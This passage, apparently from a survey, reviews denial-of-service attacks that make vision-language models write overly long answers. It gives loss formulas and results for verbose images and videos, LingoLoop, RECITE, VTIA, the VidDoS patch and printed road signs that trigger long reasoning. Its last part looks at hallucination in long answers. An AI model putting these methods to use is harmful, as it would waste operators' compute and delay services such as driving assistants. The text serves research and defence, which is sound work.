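Gao and colleagues argue that this loss is too weak on its own, for the same reason that NICGSlowDown needed a second loss: a model that still writes its usual caption will tend to stop where that caption ends. But they object to NICGSlowDown's remedy of lowering the scores of the caption's words, because a model with random sampling may write a different caption each time. Their own second loss changes all the probabilities at once:

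L₂ = Σ D(fᵢ, U) = Σ [ log V − H(fᵢ) ]

U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. Lowering L₂ spreads the probability over more tokens, so the model is more likely to depart from its usual caption.

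The second loss can also delay the end of the answer directly. If the end-of-sequence token has a 95% probability after a complete caption, the loss lowers that probability towards 1 in 30,000 by pushing the model towards a uniform distribution over 30,000 tokens. If the token is already less likely than that, as it may be in the middle of a phrase, the same loss makes stopping slightly more likely.

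The third loss makes the model's internal representations of the tokens more varied:

L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; … ; g_N]‖_*

Here gᵢ is the hidden state for token i, and the brackets stack these vectors into a matrix. Gao and colleagues wanted to increase the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions among its vectors. Rank takes only whole-number values and is very hard to optimise, so they used the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and changes smoothly. For two vectors of length 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The norm also doubles if every vector doubles in length, so a lower L₃ doesn't always mean that the answer has become more diverse.

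### Balancing the losses

The attack minimises λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ with projected gradient descent. The first loss can't exceed 1, while the second can reach the hundreds or thousands for a long answer, so fixed weights would let one loss drown out the others. Gao and colleagues recalculate the weights at every step t:

λₖ(t) = ( |L₂| / |Lₖ| ) / Tₖ(t), with Tₖ(t) = aₖ · ln t + bₖ

The ratio of losses puts all three on the same scale, and Tₖ reduces a loss's influence as the search goes on. For the stopping loss, T₁ is 10 ln t − 20, which rises from about 0.8 at step 8 to 49 at step 1,000. For the diversity loss, T₃ rises only from 1 to about 4.5 over the whole search. The search therefore focuses on the end-of-sequence token early on and gives relatively more weight to varied text later. Each new weight is 90% the old weight and 10% the newly calculated one, which smooths the changes.

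Both parts of this schedule lengthened BLIP-2's answers, which averaged 152 tokens with neither the decay over time nor the smoothing, 200 with the decay alone, 187 with the smoothing alone and 227 with both.

However, the printed formulas don't fully specify the schedule. T₁ is negative for the first seven of 1,000 steps, which would make the attack encourage stopping, but so few steps hardly matter. A more serious problem is that a₂ and b₂ are both zero, so calculating λ₂ involves dividing by zero, and the actual weight of the uncertainty loss is unclear. The weight probably wasn't a constant 1, because Gao and colleagues tried that separately by setting b₂ = 1 and got 204 tokens. They chose the constants by comparing several settings on BLIP-2, and the rejected settings gave between 132 and 216 tokens.

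### Results on four models

Gao and colleagues took 1,000 images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet. They altered each image over 1,000 steps at ε = 8, limited answers to 512 tokens and averaged three runs. BLIP and BLIP-2 received no question, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were asked what the image contained. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model | Unaltered, MS-COCO | Verbose, MS-COCO | Increase | Increase on ImageNet |
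|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 31.8× | 26.4× |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 25.7× | 30.9× |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1× | 7.8× |

The paper's headline figure for MS-COCO is a 7.87-fold increase in output length. This is the four models' mean length on verbose images, about 252 tokens, divided by their mean on unaltered images, about 32. Only MiniGPT-4's own increase is particularly close to that figure, and the average of the four separate increases would be 16.7 times. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports the headline figure alongside the range for response time, which runs from about 2 times on InstructBLIP to 24 times on BLIP.

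The largest ratios are partly due to short original answers. BLIP's answers could have become at most 51 times longer before they reached the limit, and InstructBLIP's only 8 times. But InstructBLIP's answers also gained the fewest tokens, 77, compared with 276 for MiniGPT-4, which uses the same language model. Gao and colleagues suggest that some models resist better because of differences in architecture, training and size. Size can't explain the difference between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and the experiments don't separate the effects of architecture and training.

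Verbose images also lengthened answers that are normally a few words long. In Gao and colleagues' tests, BLIP-2's average answer to questions about pictures grew from 6 to 272 tokens on one set of questions and from 6 to 280 on another that requires more reasoning.

In the same tests, NICGSlowDown reached 179 tokens on BLIP, 104 on BLIP-2, 94 on InstructBLIP and 233 on MiniGPT-4. The randomness of sampling doesn't fully explain why it produced shorter answers than verbose images did. Under greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, verbose images still produced 324 tokens on BLIP-2, compared with 195 for NICGSlowDown.

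*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verbose images on newer models as a baseline for its own method. The test used 200 MS-COCO images, greedy decoding, 300 steps instead of 1,000 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The average answer grew from 67 to 395 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 89 to 346 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 76 to 362 on InternVL3-8B. These increases of 4 to 6 times are far below BLIP's, mainly because newer models already write long captions. InstructBLIP reached 332 tokens in this test, so the settings probably explain part of its low result in the original paper.

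### Which loss does the work?

Gao and colleagues tested every combination of the three losses on BLIP-2. Its answers for unaltered images averaged 9 tokens on MS-COCO and 8 on ImageNet.

| Losses | MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 119 | 148 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 |
| Stopping and uncertainty | 178 | 218 |
| Stopping and diversity | 151 | 152 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 | 206 |
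| All three | 227 | 251 |

Surprisingly, the uncertainty loss alone lengthened answers more than the loss that targets the end-of-sequence token. Each loss alone made answers more than ten times longer, and combining all the losses produced the longest answers on both datasets. Removing the uncertainty loss from the combination shortened answers the most, by 76 tokens on MS-COCO, while removing either of the others shortened them by about 50.

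The comparison between single losses is reasonably fair. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a constant weight on a single loss makes no difference. Pairs of losses are harder to compare because Gao and colleagues chose the weights for all three losses together.

On a newer model, the extra losses may weaken the attack. Fu and colleagues tested the stopping loss alone, with equal weight on every position, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 100 MS-COCO images. The answers averaged 844 tokens, compared with 328 for the full verbose-image attack under the same limit and number of steps. Fu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and used weights that Gao and colleagues had tuned for BLIP-2, so verbose images may be able to do better. But the gap of more than 500 tokens suggests that whether the stopping loss is too weak on its own depends on the model.

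### Long answers and short failures

Raising the perturbation budget brings diminishing returns. BLIP-2 generated 141 tokens on average at ε = 4, 227 at ε = 8, 251 at ε = 16 and 287 at ε = 32. From ε = 8 to ε = 32, the average rose by only 60 tokens, while the score for perceptual difference from the original image more than quadrupled.

Averages also don't show the split between successes and failures. Gao and colleagues found that the lengths have two peaks, because a verbose image tends to produce either a long answer or a short one. They found two main types of short answer. BLIP and BLIP-2, which have no instruction tuning, often wrote an ordinary short caption. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 more often refused, with sentences such as "I am sorry, but I cannot describe the image." The perturbation had disrupted these models, but their answers took less computation instead of more. Gao and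 colleagues don't report the share of either type.

The results for different length limits give a rough idea of the split. BLIP-2 averaged 62 tokens with a limit of 128, 109 with 256, 227 with 512 and 418 with 1,024, always between 41% and 48% of the limit. A constant probability of stopping at each token can't explain this, because the value that fits the first result, about 1.3%, would give an average of only 75 tokens with a limit of 1,024.

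A mixture of two outcomes fits much better. If 40% to 45% of answers ran to the limit and the rest stayed at about 9 tokens, the averages would be close to the measured ones. The real lengths are less cleanly divided, because at a limit of 512 such a split would have a standard deviation of about 250 tokens, and the paper reports 171. Gao and colleagues may also have crafted new images for each limit, which could have improved the results at higher limits.

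The failures aren't a large obstacle for an attacker with white-box access, who can run the model on each finished image and keep only those that produce long answers. This would raise the average answer length well above the published figures. It works best if the same image succeeds every time, but the paper doesn't distinguish images that always fail from those that fail only on some random draws.

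The long answers differ in quality. For a picture of a banana and an apple hanging on wires, BLIP wrote a jumble of words about cake, art prints and oval tables. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have stronger language models, mostly wrote fluent descriptions. All four models named far more objects that weren't in the image than before.

### Verbose videos

Much the same group extended the attack to models that take video. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*, kept the stopping and uncertainty losses and replaced the third:

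L₃ = −‖[h₁; h₂; … ; h_M]‖_*

Here hⱼ is the feature vector for frame j, and M is the number of frames, which is eight in these experiments. Neighbouring frames usually show almost the same scene, so the model can give one short description. The new loss makes the frames' features less similar, so the model has to describe a video whose frames no longer seem related.

They tested three models on 500 short clips from each of two datasets, MSVD and TGIF, with ε = 8 and a limit of 512 tokens. These are the average lengths on MSVD:

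| Model | Unaltered | NICGSlowDown | Verbose videos | Increase over unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-2 | 14 | 30 | 166 | 11.9× |
| Video-Vicuna | 77 | 231 | 263 | 3.4× |
| Video-LLaMA | 60 | 173 | 180 | 3.0× |

The main reported increase, 4.04 times, is again a ratio of averages. Verbose videos produced much longer answers than the older attack only on VideoChat-2. On Video-LLaMA, the answers were 7 tokens longer.

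The results on VideoChat-2 are the best evidence that the stopping loss isn't enough. Using the stopping loss alone raised the average output on MSVD only from 14 to 28 tokens, while the uncertainty loss alone raised it to 120 and all three losses together raised it to 166. Removing the stopping loss from the three reduced the average to 133. That drop is larger than one would expect from the printed constants, which divide the stopping loss's weight by at least 100,000 and the frame loss's weight by only about 500.

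Gao and colleagues also tested whether verbose images, used as video frames, would lengthen VideoChat-2's answers. The model produced 71 tokens for a clip with one verbose frame and 105 for a clip of eight verbose frames crafted separately. It produced 134 when all the frames were optimised together with the token-diversity loss from the image attack. Joint optimisation and the new frame loss each added about 30 tokens.

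The budget matters much more for video than for images. On VideoChat-2, answers averaged 42 tokens at ε = 4, 166 at ε = 8, 450 at ε = 16 and 508 at ε = 32, where nearly every answer reached the length limit. Video may be more sensitive because eight frames give the attacker eight times as many pixels to alter. Gao and colleagues fed all the altered clips directly into the models as files, and they acknowledge that the attack may not work on scenes a camera records in real time.

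Newer video models may be harder to attack this way. *VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied verbose images to video frames for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen3-VL and Video-LLaVA. On each of three datasets, the average answer length was within half a token of that for random noise. Tang and colleagues believe that the models dilute the perturbation when they combine information from several frames. But dilution can't be a general obstacle, since a single verbose frame made VideoChat-2's answers five times longer.

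The test has other weaknesses. Tang and colleagues compared verbose images with their own attack, and some of their figures are inconsistent. For Qwen3-VL on one dataset, they list response times of 1.22 seconds for unaltered videos and 3.56 seconds for verbose images, but give the increase as −0.09 seconds. They also adapted the image attack instead of running verbose videos, which had done better on VideoChat-2 than any arrangement of verbose images.

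## What did later attacks change to make outputs longer?

Most attacks from 2025 and 2026 try to trigger output that keeps the model writing, such as a loop of repeated words or a long analysis. Verbose images instead suppress the end-of-sequence token throughout the answer, whose wording the attacker can't predict. Some of the newer attacks make the model reach its length limit on nearly every image, although verbose images also work much better when the attacker spends more time optimising them.

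### Why suppressing the end-of-sequence token is unstable

To make an answer longer, an attack must keep the model's probability of stopping low at every step, but the input affects that probability less as the output grows. *LoopLLM*, the text-only attack from the server tests described earlier, therefore relies on repetition.

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* that these attacks compute the gradient for the perturbation from a single pass through the model, which can't show how the rest of the answer will develop. If the current answer has 60 tokens, the loss doesn't cover token 600. Changing the image may also change the answer, so the next step of the search lowers the loss for a different text. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chatter Attack* that with random sampling, one unexpected token can lead the answer away from the text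 the attacker optimised the input to produce.

These arguments are reasonable, but verbose images are more reliable than earlier results suggest. Luo and colleagues reran the attack with 5,000 steps at ε = 8 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and InstructBLIP's answers averaged 1,004 tokens. Fu and colleagues used the same limit and decoding rule but only 300 steps, and the average was 332. Even with 5,000 steps, the attack was less reliable on two other models, with only 42% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 70% of Qwen2-VL's passing 1,000 tokens.

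### Targeting the places where answers end

LingoLoop, which Fu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, still suppresses the end-of-sequence token but focuses on places where the model is likely to produce it. Fu and colleagues had models describe a large collection of images, recorded the probability of stopping after each token, and averaged these probabilities by the token's part of speech. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was much more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective or the "-ing" form of a verb.

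The first of LingoLoop's two losses uses these averages as weights:

L_stop = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(eos)

Here fᵢ(eos) is the probability of stopping at position i. The weight wᵢ is larger when the previous token's part of speech often comes before the end of an answer. The stopping loss for verbose images is the same formula with every weight equal to 1.

Fu and colleagues argue that equal weights waste effort on positions where the model is unlikely to stop anyway. The waste may be smaller than they suggest, because the gradient of a very small probability is also very small. A position with a 0.01% chance of stopping has little influence on the search even with equal weights.

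The other loss encourages repetition by shrinking the model's hidden states:

L_rep = (λ/N) · Σ r̄ₖ

where r̄ₖ is the average length of the hidden-state vectors for output token k across all layers, and λ sets the strength of the loss. Fu and colleagues chose this loss after mixing ordinary images with loop-inducing ones in batches of 20. As the share of loop-inducing images rose, the hidden states became smaller and less varied, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. The experiment shows that small hidden states accompany repetition, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

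This loss pushes in nearly the opposite direction from the diversity loss for verbose images, which rewards large and varied hidden states. The two losses can't both be best for the same model, but each may suit the models it was tested on. The diversity loss alone lengthened answers on BLIP-2, but on Qwen2.5-VL-3B the full verbose-image attack did much worse than the plain stopping loss.

LingoLoop needs white-box access. Fu and colleagues tested it on the same models they used for verbose images, and report that it consistently drives models to their length limits. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ordinary answers averaged 67 tokens, so under its limit of 1,024 tokens they could grow at most about 15-fold. The plain stopping loss alone had already produced outputs of 844 tokens on this model, so the part-of-speech weights and the repetition loss could together add no more than about 180 tokens.

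The most striking result, outputs up to 367 times as long, comes from a test with relaxed limits. If ordinary answers in that test also had 67 tokens, the longest answers under attack had about 24,600.

### Starting a loop with a short target

*Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RECITE, an attack that makes the model begin to repeat itself and relies on the model to continue. A different team developed verbose images. RECITE was probably once called RECALLED. Tang and colleagues cite a July 2025 preprint under that name with almost the same authors, and RECITE's loss is still called the "Output Recall Objective".

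The attacker takes the model's ordinary answer up to the first punctuation mark and builds a target from it. One version repeats the last word several times, and another repeats the whole phrase. The attacker then alters the image to make this target more probable, using the same kind of loss as targeted steering. The target covers only the opening of the answer, so the attacker avoids having to steer the model through thousands of tokens, which would be impractical.

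The target should be short because a longer one, though more likely to start a loop, is harder to produce by perturbing the image. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested both effects on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they put the repeated phrase directly in the text prompt and left the image unaltered, the model fell into a loop in 50% of cases with five repetitions and 82% with ten. When they tried to produce the same phrases through the image, success fell from 44% with five repetitions to 6% with ten.

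Once a loop begins, the probability of the repeated token tends to rise as the answer goes on, so even random sampling rarely picks another one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues took images that had produced 500 tokens of repeated words and let the models continue. Between 96% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model, reached 2,048 tokens. Loops therefore largely avoid the problem with verbose images, which must prevent the model from stopping at many separate points in the answer.

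The tests used 50 ImageNet photographs, seven models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP families, and a perturbation budget of 0.02. The paper's formula scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so this budget is about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table gives results for three of the models with five repetitions.

| Model | Ordinary length | Success, repeated word | Length | Success, repeated phrase | Length |
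|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91 | 98% | 2,046 | 44% | 2,048 |
| LLaVA-7B | 40 | 98% | 2,048 | 38% | 2,048 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 39 | 98% | 2,030 | 72% | 2,048 |

The average lengths almost certainly exclude failed attempts, because LLaVA-7B's average is 2,048 tokens, the maximum, even though 62% of its attempts with the repeated phrase failed to start a loop. If those failed attempts produced answers of ordinary length, the average over all attempts would be about 800 tokens. The repeated word is the stronger version of the attack, with an average success rate of 94% across the seven models.

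The paper is inconsistent about how much slower the models became. The abstract reports an increase in latency of more than 26 times, but the introduction uses the same number for the increase in output length. The measured response times rose by about 31 times on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 55 times on LLaVA-7B and 6 times on InstructBLIP-7B. InstructBLIP's increase was smaller because its ordinary answers were already very slow, taking over 100 times longer than LLaVA-7B's. It is unclear why they were so slow, but they weren't any longer.

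Crafting an image took 15 to 61 seconds, while a comparable attack on the text prompt took 29 minutes to almost two hours. This supports the earlier argument that pixels are easier to optimise than words.

### Using length as a reward

Output length has no useful gradient, but an attacker can still use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. Luo and colleagues do this in their verbose-text induction attack (VTIA). They train GPT-2 XL, a small language model, to generate prompts and reward it for every token the target model produces in response. The prompt's vectors replace the image's visual tokens, so the search finds text that would cause a long answer if it took the image's place in the input.

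They then alter the image until its visual tokens resemble those vectors:

L = −mean(cᵢ) + α · std(cᵢ), with cᵢ = cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the visual token at position i, tᵢ is the prompt vector for the same position, and cᵢ is their cosine similarity. The second term penalises uneven matches, where some positions closely resemble the prompt and others barely do. TokRA uses a similar loss to make an image resemble a target picture, but here the target is text that makes the model write at length.

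Luo and colleagues say the attack makes length an explicit objective, but only the prompt search does this. The image search again uses a proxy, the closeness of the match between the vectors, which doesn't guarantee a long answer. The attack needs the weights of the image encoder and the connector, as well as the table that turns text tokens into vectors. That table is normally part of the language model, but the attack doesn't need most of that model's weights.

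The test of VTIA used 100 MS-COCO images, with the same budget, number of steps and length limit as for the verbose images. The table gives average output lengths in tokens.

| Model | Unaltered images | Verbose images | VTIA | Increase with VTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 933 | 1,024 | 121.9× |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 1,004 | 1,014 | 87.2× |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 108 | 519 | 1,024 | 9.4× |
| Qwen2-VL | 158 | 809 | 1,024 | 6.5× |

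VTIA's advantage over verbose images is small on the two older models and much larger on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. On three models, every answer reached the 1,024-token limit, so the tests don't show how long the answers would have become without it, or whether they could reach the "ten thousand words" in the paper's title.

Repetition in the input also helped. The best prompts repeated a two-token piece until it filled all the visual positions. In a test that appears to use InstructBLIP, these prompts produced outputs averaging 1,014 tokens, compared with 883 for a 32-token prompt without repetition. Luo and colleagues suggest that an image can imitate a repetitive prompt more easily because neighbouring parts of an image also tend to be similar.

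The perturbation budget still mattered. The average fell to 793 tokens at ε = 4/255 and 380 at ε = 2/255.

### One patch for many videos

A video model can dilute perturbations crafted frame by frame. Suppose it averages the features of eight frames. If only one frame carries a perturbation, the average moves one-eighth as far as that frame's features did. If all eight carry unrelated perturbations of the same strength, these partly cancel and the average moves about 35% as far. A change that has the same effect in every frame keeps its full strength. Real models combine frames in more complicated ways, but the same principle applies.

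Optimising each frame is also too slow for live video. VidDoS therefore looks for one patch that works on many videos. The attacker trains it in advance with white-box access and then pastes it into the same corner of every frame, without any further optimisation. The loss has three parts:

L = L_target + λ₁ · L_ban + λ₂ · L_stop

L_target makes a repetitive text more probable, with extra weight on its first tokens. L_ban lowers the probability that the model opens with "Yes", "No" or the end-of-sequence token, because the test questions call for a one-word answer. L_stop lowers the probability of stopping during the first few tokens.

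Tang and colleagues tested the patch on three models and three sets of videos, two of which show traffic, with answers limited to 512 tokens. Under attack, answers averaged between 164 and 463 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. NICGSlowDown and verbose images had little effect by comparison.

The largest reported increase was on Video-LLaVA, where output grew from 2 tokens to 411, or more than 205 times. The abstract also says that latency rose by more than 15 times. This seems to be an increase in seconds misreported as a multiple, because Qwen3-VL's response time rose by 15.4 seconds, from 0.16 to 15.57, which is a factor of about 97.

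An ablation on Qwen3-VL shows which parts of the loss matter:

| Loss | Average length |
|---|---|
| Repetitive target only | 58 |
| Without L_ban | 135 |
| Without L_stop | 169 |
| All three | 173 |

Suppressing the end-of-sequence token over the first few positions added only about 4 tokens when the other losses were already in use. The repetitive target and the ban on short openings produced nearly all of the increase in length. The absolute lengths are less certain, since the paper also reports averages of 395 and 487 tokens for the same model and dataset in other tests.

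The patch replaces pixels, so a viewer can see it. When Tang and colleagues added faint noise instead, the answers stayed at 2 tokens. A faint change that has to work on every video may be too weak. Dilution across frames doesn't fully explain the failure, because noise that is the same in every frame should remain after averaging.

The patch is also not fully universal. With a patch trained on one set of driving videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video produced 487 tokens on the other driving set but only 63 on general videos, fewer than the 89 it averaged on unaltered videos in the main test. The tests also used the same model that the attacker had trained the patch against.

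Tang and colleagues simulated a driving assistant that can't begin a new request until it has finished the last one. Delays then accumulate:

delay(t) = response time(t) + max(0, delay(t − 1) − Δt)

where Δt is the time between requests. If a request arrives every second and each response takes 15.57 seconds, the third response arrives about 45 seconds after its request. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to take control, so even the first response would come far too late. The simulation assumes that the assistant may write hundreds of tokens in answer to a yes/no question, which a real system has no reason to allow.

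### Longer reasoning before the answer

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives attackers another way to make the output longer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that such models may produce long, redundant reasoning even for 2 + 3. Their survey covers attacks that exploit this tendency through tampered training, misleading retrieved documents and altered inputs.

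Chatter Attack, which applies to text-only models, adds a short prefix to the prompt so that the answer opens with a brief expression of doubt. The model then keeps reconsidering its work. Miao and colleagues report answers up to 31.5 times longer on a set of school mathematics problems.

An attacker can also place a demanding task in front of a robot's camera. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) put readable text, such as a printed sign, into road scenes. The vision-language model reads the text as part of the scene and writes a much longer response before it chooses an action. The attacker doesn't need gradients, hidden pixel changes or knowledge of the robot's prompt.

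Most signs don't make the output longer. Han and colleagues started with sentences from five categories that tend to demand reasoning and measured how much each one lengthened the response. They then used a genetic algorithm to combine parts of the best sentences. Generating a full response for every candidate would take too long, because the most successful candidates are also the slowest. They found that certain words in the first 32 tokens of a response indicate that it will be long, so they scored candidates by these words and ran only the best ones in full.

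In tests on 3,000 new road images and three models, every resulting sign increased latency on average, by up to 6.96 times. Printed text increased it by up to 4.74 times. These increases are smaller than those from pixel attacks, but the method requires much less access.

Han and colleagues call the effect "overthinking", although some of it may be ordinary instruction-following. In their worked example, the sign has requests for several pieces of extra analysis written on it, and the model's response begins with a statement that it will provide them. A model that follows such a sign has mistaken part of the scene for an instruction, and hasn't necessarily reasoned too long about the driving decision.

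### Repetitive and varied output

Repetition reliably makes an answer long, but it is easier to detect than varied text. A simple program can count repeated word sequences, whereas a long, varied answer may look like a proper response to a difficult request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish "overthinking", which is excessive output that stays relevant to the task, from "unbounded drift", which covers loops and other output that the task no longer determines. They place LingoLoop and RECITE in the second category.

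An operator can recognise a RECITE loop early. Nearly all the loops of repeated words that reached 500 tokens continued to 2,048, so detecting and stopping them at 500 could avoid about three-quarters of the output. However, some loops vary their wording, and a filter that detects only exact repetition could miss them. In one example from Gao, Zhang and colleagues, related forms of the repeated word also became more probable, so a penalty on the exact word made the model more likely to switch to one of them.

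How much an attacked answer repeats itself also depends on the model. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared in the same answer. Under their attack, which uses only the length of finished answers as feedback, this share rose from 8% to 66% on InternVL3 but only from 0.4% to 3% on LLaVA-1.5. Answers also grew much more on InternVL3 (320%) than on LLaVA-1.5 (45%).

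Xing and colleagues tried a filter that stops an answer when more than 30% of the four-token sequences in a 128-token window are repeats. It cut off only 26 of 100 attacked answers from InternVL3, even though the average answer was very repetitive. The model may have repeated passages longer than 128 tokens, in which case a single window would contain no repetition.

Varied output hides the attack better than repetitive output, but it gives the model more chances to stop, because each completed sentence or argument is a natural place to end. A loop may never reach such a place. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may therefore have to accept shorter answers or more failures.

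### Comparing the increases

The table gives the range of average lengths across the models and datasets in each test. The RECITE row covers only repeated words and successful attempts. The VidDoS increases come from dividing the average lengths, because the paper's printed increases don't always match those lengths.

| Method | What the attacker optimises | Access | Limit in tokens | Ordinary length | Length under attack | Increase |
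|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose images, rerun by Luo and colleagues | Late stopping, uncertainty and diversity | White-box | 1,024 | 8–158 | 519–1,004 | 5–111× |
| LingoLoop | Late stopping and small hidden states | White-box | 1,024 | 67 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Close to the limit | About 15×, or up to 367× with relaxed limits |
| RECITE | A short repeated target | White-box | 2,048 | 34–197 | 2,021–2,048 | 10–59× |
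| VTIA | Resemblance to a prompt that causes long answers | Encoder, connector and text vectors | 1,024 | 8–158 | 1,014–1,024 | 6–122× |
| VidDoS | A repeated target and no short opening | White-box | 512 | 2–89 | 164–463 | 4–206× |
| Signs by Han and colleagues | Words that indicate a long response | Black-box | Set by the operator | Measured as latency | Measured as latency | Up to 7× |

The last column doesn't reliably show which attack is strongest because, like the earlier ratios for verbose images and VMA, it depends heavily on the ordinary answer length and the token limit. VTIA produced answers of exactly 1,024 tokens on both BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, but this was an increase of 122 times on BLIP-2 and 6.5 times on Qwen2-VL. VidDoS had a larger increase, 206 times, with an answer of only 411 tokens.

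The number of extra tokens is a better measure of the operator's cost. VTIA added 866 tokens to Qwen2-VL's average answer, and VidDoS added 409 to Video-LLaVA's. Researchers can compare reliability by the share of answers that reach the length limit, if they count every attempt and give each attack the same limit and number of optimisation steps. Luo and colleagues' comparison with verbose images comes closest to meeting these conditions.

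## Do longer answers themselves contain more hallucination?

Longer answers usually contain a larger share of false statements, even for unaltered images, but length alone probably doesn't explain how much hallucination verbose images cause. Gao and colleagues designed these images only to lengthen answers, but they also greatly increased the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. The table shows the change in this share, called CHAIRᵢ, and in average answer length.

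| Model | Tokens, MS-COCO | CHAIRᵢ, MS-COCO | CHAIRᵢ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 11.4% → 79.9% | 22.3% → 89.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 12.0% → 52.3% | 25.3% → 69.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 23.7% → 55.6% | 40.1% → 69.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 19.4% → 46.7% | 29.2% → 65.5% |

Answer length is a poor predictor of these scores. Under attack, BLIP and MiniGPT-4 gave answers of almost the same length, but 80% of the objects BLIP mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 47% for MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP's answers only about doubled in length, but its score rose by more than MiniGPT-4's.

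To decide which objects were in each image, Gao and colleagues used SEEM, a model that automatically divides an image into labelled regions. If SEEM misses an object, a correct mention of it counts as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues warned that relying on segmentation labels alone inflates hallucination rates. The problem may be worse for long answers, which tend to mention more small background objects. But missed objects are unlikely to explain most of a rise from 11% to 80%. For example, BLIP's answer under attack for a picture of a cat watching television mentions bears, pizzas, a bus and laptops.

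### Real effects and counting effects

Some hallucination scores rise with length even if the model is just as accurate. Suppose each object mention has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains at least one false object is then

3 mentions: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

30 mentions: 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The expected share of false mentions is 10% in both cases. CHAIRᵢ measures this share, so its rise under attack isn't explained by the model naming more objects. But the share of sentences or captions with at least one false object can rise just because each one names more objects. Gao and colleagues also report that the share of sentences with a false object rose from 38% to 75% on InstructBLIP, and some of that increase could have this cause.

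Both effects appear without an attack. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 400 MS-COCO images under different length limits.

| Limit in tokens | Average words | CHAIRᵢ | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 17.9% | 51.3% |

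The longest captions have 1.7 times as many words as the shortest. If they also had 1.7 times as many object mentions, with no change in accuracy, the share of captions with a false object would rise from 28% to 1 − 0.72^1.7, or about 43%. The extra mentions therefore account for roughly 15 points of the 23-point increase, and the rest comes from less accurate text.

These figures also give an estimate for the later text alone. The model used greedy decoding, so the short captions should be the openings of the long ones. If object mentions are spread evenly, the false share in the added words is

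(84.2 × 17.9% − 49.5 × 10.7%) / (84.2 − 49.5) ≈ 28%

This is over two and a half times the rate in the opening words. The estimate is rough because another run in the same paper gave a CHAIRᵢ of 15.6% for captions of about 61 words, nearly two percentage points above the value in the table.

### Why later text is less accurate

The same pattern appears in many models. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) divided each object's position in the answer by the answer's length and found that hallucinated objects cluster towards the end. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) found the same in 16,000 InstructBLIP captions that people had labelled. *IKOD* (2025) compared real and hallucinated objects within the same caption on eight models. The hallucinated objects came later by 5 to 22% of the caption's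 length, and the models' attention to the image was slightly lower when they generated those objects.

One possible reason is that errors accumulate. When *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of captions, the model produced fewer in later sentences. Earlier text can also mislead the model without being clearly false. In an example from *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but only four when the researchers hid the words it had already written, including "several".

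The model may also run out of things to describe. It can't truthfully name thirty different objects in an image with only five recognisable ones, so if it has to keep naming new objects, it must eventually invent some. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that this need for new content, not length itself, causes the errors. They cropped images to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe, and hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer. The same happened when they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. The second test is weaker evidence against length, because a model given two sentences of description is already partway through the task.

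Position in the answer is also hard to separate from difficulty. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* points out that models usually describe the main objects first and small details later. A model might make just as many mistakes about those details if it described them first.

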